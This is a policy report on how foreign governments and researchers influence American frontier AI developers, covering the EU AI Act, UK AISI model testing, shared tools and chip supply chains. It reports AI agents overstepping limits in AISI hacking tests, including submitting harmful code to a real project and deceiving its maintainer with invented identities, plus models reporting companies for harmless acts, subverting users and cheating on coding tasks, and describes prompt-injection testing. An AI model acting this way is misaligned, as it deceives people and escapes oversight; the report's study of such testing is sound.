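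A foreign headquarters does not exempt a company that sells AI in Europe from the Act, although Hajdari writes that the non-EU companies have no legal obligation to follow it. *The EU AI Act Beyond Europe* (2026), a study of organisations in South Africa, Nigeria, Kenya and Egypt, distinguishes four kinds of exposure to the Act. The Act may apply directly, a European customer may write the Act's requirements into a contract, a company may need to show good AI governance to win European business, or it may expect questions from its own regulator. Any of these could lead a Kenyan bank to cite the Act without changing the products it offers Kenyans.

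According to Digital Watch's *Corporate AI governance gaps highlighted in UNESCO report*, the data come from public disclosures and company survey answers, so they record what companies say about themselves. Most of the companies use AI in other lines of business and do not train frontier models. The Brussels Times' opinion article *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* takes the findings as a sign that the Brussels Effect is reviving. It also acknowledges that American companies responded to earlier EU digital laws by making Europe-only versions of their products.

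### Copying by other governments

Few governments have copied the AI Act as a whole. A CEPA study found that Peru stood out for its two AI laws that follow the European model, although analysts doubted it could enforce them. Only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks, and the Canadian bill lapsed in January 2025 when Parliament's session ended.

The Act's terms have spread further than its duties. Schwab and colleagues trace the legal idea of "general-purpose AI" to the Act and find that 16 of the 20 jurisdictions they studied address at least three of four areas: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. But three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, and almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings. Stronger copies of the Act may still come, as Kenya and Nigeria are drafting some of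 the most demanding duties for developers in the sample.

Governments also have reasons not to copy European rules. Lancieri (2025) argues in *AI regulation* that governments use AI, privacy and intellectual property rules to compete with one another, while companies try to shape those rules for their own benefit. If rules differ too much, companies can move work to wherever the rules are most lenient, or face incompatible demands. Both problems push countries with similar interests to form groups with common rules. But the stakes are high and interests differ, so Lancieri also expects strong pressure towards isolation. On this account, European rules are more likely to spread among like-minded countries than across the world, and the United States under its present government would probably not be one of those countries.

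California and New York have passed laws much like the Code. CSIS attributes the broad agreement between American and European rules to a "complex coevolution between governments and companies", which makes it hard to say who borrowed from whom. Both California's legislators and the Code's drafters could draw on the frameworks that developers wrote for themselves in 2023.

The details of California's SB 53 suggest that it was not copied from the EU's rules. It uses the computing threshold from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, not the EU's. Schwab and colleagues cite a comparison by Gomez and others, which found that the law's main terms, "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", have no direct counterpart in the EU's rules.

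If Illinois's SB 315 takes effect, the state will require by law the outside evaluation that developers agree to when they sign the EU's voluntary Code. Developers would then have less reason to limit such evaluation to Europe, whether or not the bill's drafters had the Code in mind.

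## Government testing of models in the United Kingdom and the EU

A law governing sales affects a developer late, when the model is nearly finished. A foreign government can have some influence earlier if the developer lets government experts test the model and then acts on what they find. Britain has relied on this approach since 2023, mostly through AISI, which needs developers' consent to test their models. The EU has a binding law but much less capacity for testing. In 2026 both found that their access to the most powerful American models depended partly on the White House.

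### How a test can change a model

Testing before release begins with an access agreement. The developer decides whether to let AISI use an unreleased model, and the two sides agree which version AISI will receive, for how long and with which safeguards switched off. Testers often want the safeguards off because a criminal may find a way round them, and the government wants to know what the model could then do. AISI and developers do not appear to have published the full terms of any such agreement.

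AISI also needs a secure place to run its tests, and its arrangements proved inadequate in the summer of 2026. During hacking tests, it had given AI agents internet access so that they had the same tools as a real attacker, and it had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions AISI recorded, which occurred in 10 of 122 runs. In one case, an agent submitted harmful code to a real open-source project, then used invented identities to urge its maintainer to accept it. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm.

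AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after this. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes it made with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reconsidered how it designs them. It resumed most testing around 1 October. Developers also have a commercial interest in these precautions, since a leak from a government laboratory could give their unreleased model to a rival or a spy.

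Some of AISI's tests measure what a model can do. To test hacking, it builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model has to break into. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview became the first model to finish a 32-step attack on one of these ranges, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that a month later, a newer version succeeded in six of ten attempts. It also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten.

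Ten attempts are too few to show that the newer version was twice as good at the first attack. The result on Cooling Tower is firmer evidence of progress, because no model had completed that range before. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that by December OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the hardest range AISI had built. A range that every new model can complete no longer helps testers compare models, so AISI has to keep building harder ranges.

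AISI's testers also attack a model's safeguards, looking for jailbreaks. They privately report what they find to the developer, which can retrain the model, add a filter, delay the release or do nothing. Private reporting gives the company time to fix a flaw before criminals learn of it, but makes AISI's influence hard for outsiders to measure.

AISI then publishes some of its results. It released its assessment of Mythos Preview the Monday after Anthropic announced the model, and cautioned that it could not be sure whether Mythos could successfully attack well-defended systems. Customers and other governments can learn from published results what a model can do, and publication puts some pressure on a developer that has ignored a warning. Testing can also help a government even if the developer doesn't change the model. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the government had already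 acted on the Mythos findings, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

### AISI's resources and record

AISI is a directorate of a government department and has more than 100 technical specialists, according to Narayan's statement to Parliament (2026) in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*. It can pay above standard government rates and has hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Its budget is £80 million a year. In December, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, compared that figure with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, which is over 25,000 times as much.

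No law requires developers to give AISI their models. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that AISI relies on the companies' goodwill, and that changing this would take legislation. They also credit AISI with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, citing a government annual report. There appears to be no public count of how many of these the developers fixed.

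In September 2025 OpenAI said that AISI had sent it more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and that some had led to engineering fixes. The same month, Anthropic said that British and American government testers had found a universal jailbreak that evaded its usual detection methods, and that it had restructured its safeguards in response rather than just blocking that jailbreak. These are the companies' own accounts, but they describe changes to safeguards that protect users in every country.

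In response to the incident during AISI's tests, Anthropic paused some external hacking tests and tightened containment and monitoring. It acknowledged that failures in both security controls and the model's behaviour had contributed to the incident. eWeek also reports that Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulation runs with Mythos 5.1, down from roughly 80 percent with an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic may have improved the model partly because of what AISI's testers saw, but it had found similar problems in its own tests that summer.

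### Access to Mythos in Britain and the EU

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a restricted group of 12 American technology companies and about 40 other organisations. AISI was testing the model almost immediately. When Politico asked eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about it, only Germany's said it was in talks with Anthropic. The company had explained to the German agency how the model worked but had not let the agency test it.

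The European Commission did no better, and by mid-May it still had no access to Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic. OpenAI had meanwhile offered the Commission GPT-5.5 Cyber on its own initiative, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, would not say whether the Commission had requested Mythos and gave no details of how it would keep such a model secure.

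Capacity is one explanation for the difference between Britain and the EU. *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* (Schaefer, 2026) quotes Harry Law, a Cambridge researcher, who called the EU's AI Office "an unknown quantity" and said Britain's AISI had a proven record. The AI Office was short of safety staff, partly because it had lost candidates over rigid pay and slow hiring. Anthropic had signed the EU's Code of Practice, so it was not refusing to deal with Brussels in general.

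The EU's AI Act also gave it little help that spring. Laura Caroli, who helped draft the Act, said the EU was sidelined because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the European market. Even if the Act had applied, the AI Office could not have demanded access to the model until August.

The US government's position may have mattered as much as either of these. Schaefer reports that by May it opposed any wider access to Mythos on security grounds. AISI had run its first tests in April, so Britain may have gained access partly because it asked before the White House took a close interest. That possibility makes the Mythos case weaker evidence that British expertise was more effective than European law in securing access.

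In September, about three months after Mythos 5 launched, the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing it. The AI Office had by then gained its legal power to evaluate models, but ENISA got access through months of negotiation. Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not test. The AI Act has been more useful for obtaining documents, which the UK's AISI has no power to demand.

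### The White House's request to test first

Britain lost its advantage over the EU the same month, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to AISI. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations had received it. Anthropic did not publicly explain the decision, but said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that it was working with the US government to include international partners as quickly as possible.

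British officials feared that American companies were becoming protectionist, but the evidence at that point was mixed. Around the same time, OpenAI had let AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release. Anthropic may have had practical reasons for waiting, since it had just paused some external hacking tests and AISI had paused its own riskiest ones.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day. The aim was to secure American systems before allies received the models. A senior US official told Politico that the White House wanted this "because they're American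 companies" and that it had been the policy for every new frontier model.

The official's account is hard to check. AISI tested Fable 5 and Mythos 5 before their launch in June, but so did the US government, and American testers may have gone first. An American review does not prevent AISI from testing a model if the developer leaves enough time for both before release. It seems the developers did not leave enough time before 22 September, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that AISI would not get to test the companies' new models.

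British ministers lobbied to restore access. They spoke to developers at a gathering King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland, and to developers and US officials around the UN General Assembly in New York. On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies immediately responded to questions about the reported reversal, according to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

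Narayan told Parliament the next day that the government had worked with the developers and the US government "to retain access" before release. He said AISI was already evaluating the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was less certain about the future, and said in an interview that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

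| Model | Release in 2026 | Testing by AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April, to selected partners | Tested in April |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 9 June | Tested before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around early September | Tested before launch |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to American partners | No access before launch |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly no access before launch |
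| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | 9 November | Tested, with findings in Anthropic's launch documents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Autumn | Tested by 2 December, but perhaps only after release |

The best evidence that access really returned comes from Anthropic's next major release, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. The two models' system card, in which Anthropic describes its tests of them, has a section on AISI's testing. That section appears in the contents of *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the card by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Developers normally publish a system card at launch, so AISI almost certainly had the model beforehand.

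The evidence about OpenAI is weaker. AISI's results for GPT-6.2 Astra became public after the model went on sale, so they do not show when the institute got access. AISI has therefore regained early access to at least one of the two companies' models, and there have been no reports since October of either company refusing access.

### Whether voluntary access can last

Keegan McBride, of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, argued in September that the withholding of Mythos 5.1 was "just the start". He said Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, so a British-led network of institutes with early access to American models can look like an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. He called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI for more than another two years "unserious".

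The September request supports McBride's argument about dependence. The White House could interrupt AISI's work by asking two companies for a favour, without an export order like the one it had used in June or any other legal instrument. Anthropic had an obvious reason to agree, because it had lost its biggest models for more than two weeks in June. But McBride also expected access to get worse, and so far it has recovered. Two months is too short a time to establish a trend.

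A more hopeful reading is that Britain helped reverse the decision, more likely through ministers' lobbying than through AISI's skill alone. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, says AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI, its American counterpart. If he is right, the United States loses useful information about its own models when it excludes AISI. But AISI was just as skilled in September, when the White House sidelined it, so skill alone cannot explain the reversal. The White House was also becoming more interested in AI safety for its own reasons, and two days before the reported reversal its new task force had told developers to report security incidents. Neither government has published what Britain offered or why the United States changed its position.

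Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude from the dispute that AISI should become useful in ways that depend less on early access, for example by helping to set the standards that British companies would have to meet to test AI for hospitals and power networks. This work would give AISI a role if Washington cut off access again, but it would not show what an unreleased model could do.

Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that an institute relying on voluntary cooperation "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Compulsory testing would have helped with some, but not all, of the models that AISI missed. Britain could have made testing a condition of selling Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's two September models there. But a British law based on sales would not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic at first supplied only to American organisations,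 just as the EU's law did not cover Mythos Preview in April.

A legal duty might still help a developer resist an informal request from the White House, because the company could reply that it had to show its model to AISI or give up British sales. That reply would not work against a formal export order, since British law cannot authorise an American company to break American law. The EU's experience also suggests that a legal power achieves little without people who can run the tests. Britain already has those people, so a law could add more there than it has in the EU.

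### Proposals for compulsory testing in Britain

Britain has no law on the safety of frontier models. On 12 October, Narayan announced that AISI had kept its access and promised to "legislate wherever necessary", according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). The most readily available bill for this was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which was then in the House of Lords and protects services such as hospitals, energy and drinking water.

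The government tabled an amendment to the bill on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, its purpose is to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent more of them. The government would consult the industry before making detailed regulations.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), an opinion article, interprets the clause much more broadly. On this reading, ministers could inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and penalise those that refused. A developer could come under the bill as a critical supplier if, for example, an energy company used its model. The clause would then give Britain some power over foreign developers through their customers, without a separate AI law, though how much would depend on the later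 regulations.

Smith objects that Parliament had very little time to examine the clause, and that more regulation could delay British access to new models. The article cites GovAI's figures on late releases, but GovAI attributed those delays mainly to data protection law, not safety testing.

On 18 November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of any legal power to obtain models, to require independent checks of developers' safety claims, or to stop a release. It recommends closing all ten and placing a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. The committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Even if AISI had full access to a model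 and found a serious danger, the developer could still release the model.

The head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, also supported independent testing in a speech in Doha on 5 December. The Next Web's *MI6 chief wants crisis hotlines with China and AI testing before release* (2026) reports that she asked developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" to open their models, including open-weight ones, to independent testers before release. She compared this to the safety checks on aircraft and medicines.

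Speaking on the BBC the next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a compulsory testing law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that British legislation can do little to restrain an industry concentrated in the United States and China, and that Britain could lose access to the technology it needs to defend itself if it acted alone. Britain buys nearly all its frontier AI from abroad, so losing access is a real danger, and attackers could still use the models that British defenders lacked.

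But Reynolds was responding to a proposal to slow AI development as much as a proposal to test models. Several developers already let AISI test their models voluntarily, so requiring them to do so would add little to their costs and give them little commercial reason to leave Britain. The greater risk is that Washington would treat the law as an attack on American companies and respond with tariffs or another request to withhold models. A law that let AISI delay or forbid a release would also cost developers more than one that only required access.

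For now, the British government wants to agree common safeguards with other countries during its G20 presidency in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before those negotiations finish.

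## How research done outside the United States enters practice

Researchers outside the United States can influence American developers without any legal authority, because a company can use a published method. Governments also ask researchers to help write rules and to prepare a shared scientific assessment of AI. It is easiest to prove that a developer has adopted foreign research when the company names a foreign test or tool in the system card it publishes with a model. Even then, the card may show only that the company ran a test, not that the result changed the model.

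### A Swiss test in xAI's model cards

In June 2024 six researchers at ETH Zurich, several of whom also worked for the company Invariant Labs, published *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test of prompt injection. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in an email, web page or file, hoping that an AI agent will obey them. *AgentDojo* simulates email, messaging, travel and banking services. The agent gets an ordinary task, such as counting the day's appointments, but something it reads while doing the task contains the attacker's order, such as sending a security code to a stranger. The first version had 97 ordinary tasks and 629 combinations of a task with an attack.

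After each run, a program checks the simulated accounts for whether the agent completed its assigned task and whether it carried out the attacker's. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another AI model as the judge because a hidden instruction that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Attacks on the best agents of the time succeeded in less than a quarter of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, since weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when they tried.

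Fourteen months later, xAI (2025) used AgentDojo in its model card for Grok 4. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) used it again for a later model in the series and reports that 33 percent of attacks succeeded. The result did not stop xAI from releasing the model, but it did give customers information about a weakness.

xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), from August, does not mention AgentDojo and reports no results for prompt injection. The company may still run the test privately. But nothing obliged it to publish a score, and it could stop using a voluntary test as easily as it had started.

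### Inspect and Petri

AISI's testing software, Inspect, gives AI agents tasks, lets them use tools in a sealed environment, scores the results and records what the agents did. It does this in the same way for any developer's model, which makes results easier to repeat and compare. AISI made the software public in May 2024 and says more than 240 people have since contributed to the main code. A companion collection has over 200 ready-made tests. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* credits Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute in Toronto with helping to build the collection.

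Apollo Research, a London group that tests models for deception, replaced its own software with Inspect after a three-month trial. *Apollo is adopting Inspect* mentions Inspect's secure environments for agents and its development team, which often answered complex questions within hours. The American evaluator METR also built its testing platform on Inspect.

Inspect reached developers' system cards through Petri, an auditing tool that Anthropic built on Inspect and released in October 2025, as The Decoder reports. A researcher describes a situation in a few sentences. An auditor model then generates the details, such as a company with staff and emails, and interacts with the model under test. Another model scores the conversation for deception, flattery and other faults. Anthropic used Petri to test 14 models in 111 scenarios and found that models sometimes tried to report a company for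 harmless acts, such as dumping clean water in the ocean.

Anthropic says it has used Petri to assess the alignment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026 xAI audited Grok 4.20 with an internal tool derived from Petri. Grok 4.20 took subversive action against its user in 14 percent of the relevant scenarios, compared with 23 percent for Grok 4. Anthropic's safety testing therefore uses British government software. xAI's probably did too, although xAI names only Petri in its model card.

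AISI has also adopted a tool from Anthropic, called Petri. It used an early version when it tested Sonnet 4.5, and now relies on Petri to test whether models would sabotage AI research. To keep Petri out of any AI developer's control, Anthropic has since handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit founded by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire.

Inspect, AISI's shared software, gives the institute some influence over how American companies test their models but no say over what happens after testing, because it doesn't specify which results should stop a release.

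### A training method with two origins

Developers often train a finished model further on examples of a particular task, and the model can learn unwanted behavior from the examples along with the useful skill. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) describes a remedy that takes little extra work. With this method, developers add an instruction requesting the unwanted behavior to the training examples, train the model as usual, and then leave the instruction out when people use the model. The researchers worked at University College London, the Center on Long-Term Risk, McGill University in Montreal and AISI.

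In a simple demonstration, researchers trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematical answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When the training examples came with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered new questions in English, but still often in capitals. This is probably because the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training puts less pressure on the model to change its general behaviour.

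The same approach worked on a more serious problem. Training a model to write insecure code can make it hostile or deceptive in unrelated conversations. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the model still learned to write insecure code, but the wider misbehaviour almost disappeared.

Anthropic later said it had started using the technique in training Claude. Its researchers had found that a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks can become misaligned more broadly, and that a mild prompt of this kind during training largely prevents the spread. Anthropic also found that longer training sometimes weakens the effect, and that it can be hard to choose a good prompt in advance. This is the strongest documented case here of a safety method being used in production training, but it is weaker evidence of foreign influence. Anthropic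 credits Tan and colleagues with the name but says it was working on the same idea concurrently, so Claude's training might have been much the same without their paper.

Adoption is harder to trace when the research concerns a company's policies. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that leading developers drew on its researchers' work for their safety frameworks. GovAI is describing its own influence, so without confirmation from the companies, the adoption is only presumed.

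### Who drafted the EU's Code of Practice

The European Commission appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of the Code, and about a thousand companies, academics and other participants commented on their work. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist in Montreal, chaired the group on technical safeguards. Matthias Samwald of the Medical University of Vienna chaired the group on risk assessment, and Marietje Schaake, a former Dutch member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on how companies govern risk. Nuria Oliver, a Spanish computer scientist, and Alexander Peukert, a German law professor, led the work on transparency and copyright. The vice-chairs included Markus Anderljung of GovAI. Three of the 13, including Schaake, worked in the United States, at Stanford University.

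The drafters published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final text in July 2025. The first draft listed six systemic risks. By the third, large-scale discrimination and the automation of AI research were no longer on the list that every company must analyse. The other four stayed in the final Code: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The number of safety commitments fell from 16 in the third draft to ten in the final text, partly because the drafters merged some.

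The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that Bengio chairs, has a section on each of the four surviving risks. The Code therefore fits the concerns of the researchers involved, but the overlap does not show which document influenced the other. Developers' own safety frameworks also covered several of the same risks.

The rules on company governance offer more specific evidence of research entering practice. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses Commitment 8, which requires each signatory to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring the people who manage it, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. GovAI researchers had argued in 2024 for internal audit teams at frontier developers, to give boards a better view of risky work. Anderljung was then a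 vice-chair of the group drafting the governance rules.

GovAI also says the drafting of the Code drew on its work, so its research could plausibly have influenced the text directly. But the European Commission compares these rules with best practice in other safety-critical industries, and the drafters could have taken the idea from there. No public record appears to show which source they used.

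In February 2026, Christoph listed several other research proposals that had not made it into the EU's rules. Researchers at RAND, an American think tank with European offices, wanted a task force to set standards for evaluating models, so that results would be reproducible and regulators elsewhere could reuse them. The AI Evaluator Forum had written minimum conditions for outside evaluators, covering independence, access and disclosure. The Code is reviewed every two years, so researchers should have another opportunity in 2027.

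### How the International AI Safety Report is written and used

The British government asked Bengio to chair the assessment after the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. AISI and Mila, Bengio's research institute in Montreal, run the secretariat.

More than 30 people write the *International AI Safety Report*. Outside specialists comment on early drafts, and a combined draft then goes to senior academic advisers, companies, civil society groups and an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers decide which comments to accept. No government approves the wording, and the report makes no policy recommendations. The UK government's notice on the report (2024) says the text should explain where experts disagree and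 can record dissenting views.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI reviewed the 2026 edition, but xAI is not among the listed reviewers. China nominated a member of the advisory panel, while the United States did not. The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition after supporting the first. American researchers still took part, and about a third of the writers were at American institutions.

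The documented uses of the assessment mostly spread its findings. The UK government expects panel members to promote them in their own countries. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources publishes a page on the 2026 edition that names the country's panel member and contributors. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, and the organisers planned to showcase the assessment at India's AI summit. There is much less evidence that the assessment has led a government to change a law or a developer to change a model.

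An annual assessment also goes out of date quickly. According to the February edition, AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, but models released since then can do far more.

### Access to models

How much a researcher abroad can do depends on how closely the work has to involve the newest models.

| Kind of research | What the researcher needs | Who can cut off access |
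|---|---|---|
| Reviewing how developers report their tests | Published system cards | The developer, by publishing less |
| Testing a model that is on sale | A paid account | The developer, or the US government through an export order |
| Retraining a model or studying its internal workings | Usually open weights | Nobody, once the weights are public |
| Testing an unreleased or restricted model | A private agreement | The developer, sometimes at the White House's request |

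*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, compares the card with earlier ones from Anthropic and with cards from OpenAI and Google to judge how much outsiders could verify. This approach can reveal missing evidence, but it cannot test whether the developer's results are right.

Paid accounts have limits even without political restrictions. Debenedetti and colleagues could not study Claude 3 Opus in depth because Anthropic limited their number of requests, so they ran their detailed experiments on GPT-4o. Tan and colleagues retrained GPT-4.1 through OpenAI's service, then repeated experiments on Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If OpenAI closed that service, anyone with suitable hardware could still repeat the work on Qwen.

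Published technical research crosses borders easily. Code from Zurich and a training method from London both reached American companies within about a year. Borders also matter little for work that older or smaller models can support, since inoculation worked on a version of Qwen with only seven billion parameters, but they do matter for research that requires the newest models.

While Anthropic limited Claude Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September 2026, foreign researchers could study only Fable 5.1, its more heavily safeguarded counterpart. They could look for gaps in the safeguards but could not easily find out what the model would do without them. AISI had far more access in 2025, when government testers received systems at several stages of development and internal security information, according to eWeek.

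### Grants for researchers abroad

The largest fund of this kind in the record, the Alignment Project, gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects in its first round. AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Recipients could also get cloud computing, credits for commercial models, and advice from AISI's researchers. The British, Canadian and Australian governments support the fund, as do Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and OpenAI.

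OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, according to the UK government, or about a fifth of the fund's first round. Research outside the United States can therefore depend on American developers for money as well as models. In February 2026 the British government announced that a second round was due to open, but the project's website now says a similar programme is unlikely this year. AISI still expects to offer other academic grants.

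Researchers can save money by reusing AISI's work. Its *Engineering Playbook*, published in June 2026, explains how to isolate dangerous tests, log calls to commercial models, and run the largest open-weight models on a supercomputer. A government setting up its own testing institute could copy much of this but would still have to pay for the computers and staff.

### Where safety researchers work

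There appears to be no reliable count of AI safety researchers by country, but applications to the Alignment Project give some idea of how widely interest has spread. Griffin (2026), in *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*, reports more than 800 from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The first 60 grants went to eight countries. Of the 34 people who wrote the 2026 international assessment, about a third had American affiliations and another third had British ones. Neither group is a representative sample, but both suggest that many more countries have people who want to do this work than have well-funded places to do it.

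On this evidence, Britain, home to AISI and Google DeepMind, is the strongest centre outside the United States. GovAI brings researchers to Oxford for three-month fellowships, and in 2024 it received 9,700 applications and hosted 36 fellows. Some of that year's graduates went on to the British science department, the EU's AI Office, the US Commerce Department and Google DeepMind. Research from abroad can therefore also enter practice when researchers take jobs in government or at an AI company, though this is much harder to trace than a citation in a system card.

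Moving to a developer's American headquarters usually requires a visa. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for the H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers from abroad. A frontier developer can afford the fee for someone it badly wants, but a small research nonprofit may not be able to. No one appears to have documented the fee's effect on safety research.

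Working in a developer's foreign office avoids the visa problem, but American export law still applies. The June order at first covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. A similar order to Alphabet could bar much of Google DeepMind's London staff from using models they had helped to build.

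## Chips, data centres and purchasing as sources of leverage

The United States can cut foreigners off from American models, as it did in June, but American developers depend on foreign companies for their chips. In principle, the Netherlands, Taiwan or South Korea could block sales to American developers unless the developers met a safety condition. None of the three appears to have tried. The Netherlands has restricted exports of chipmaking machines to China, but largely because the United States asked it to.

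### The steps outside the United States

To make AI chips, manufacturers use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers, a process called lithography. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026). ASML gets its optics from a single German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. According to ASML's annual report, as quoted in a post on longform.social, ASML "would be materially unable to conduct its business" if Zeiss could not keep up its production.

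TSMC then makes the chip in Taiwan. It had 72.5 percent of the world market for contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure includes chips for phones and cars. For leading AI chips alone, TSMC's share is close to 100 percent.

An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The speed of this memory often limits how large a model can be and how fast it responds. In the second quarter, the South Korean companies SK Hynix and Samsung had 50 and 33 percent of the market, and the American company Micron had 18 percent, according to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026).

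| Step | Main supplier | Market share | Rough time to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, with optics from Zeiss | 100 percent | Probably more than ten years |
| Contract chipmaking | TSMC | 72.5 percent | Four to five years for one factory, much longer for all of them |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung | 83 percent | Several years |

The replacement times are estimated from past experience. ASML began studying EUV in 1997, according to backiee's *ASML Holding*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and chipmakers did not use the machines for mass production until about 2019. A second company would at least know that the technology works. China has had strong reasons to build its own lithography machines, but Chinese machines meet only about 1 percent of its needs, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. AlgeriaTech's *Beyond EUV*, a weaker source, puts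 China five to ten years behind ASML even in the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) technology.

TSMC announced its first factory in Arizona in May 2020 and began mass production there in late 2024. A rival without TSMC's experience would probably take longer. Memory would be the easiest of the three to replace because Micron already makes it, but Micron would need more than five times its present output to supply the whole market.

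### How a supplier could attach a condition

Suppose the Dutch government wanted American developers to accept outside testing. It could require ASML to get a licence for each machine it sent to Taiwan, and grant the licence only if TSMC agreed to make AI chips solely for customers who passed on the testing requirement. Nvidia would then have to impose it on the cloud companies, and the cloud companies on the developers that rent their computers. Taiwan could impose the requirement on TSMC directly.

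The law might not allow governments to use export controls to require testing of AI models. EU member states issue their own export licences, and the Dutch government announced a national control list in 2023. CSIS therefore seems to overstate the limits when it writes that the Netherlands and Japan cannot control goods outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among more than 40 countries on exports with military uses. But the Dutch government justified its list on national security grounds, and a court might not accept the same justification for a rule about testing AI models.

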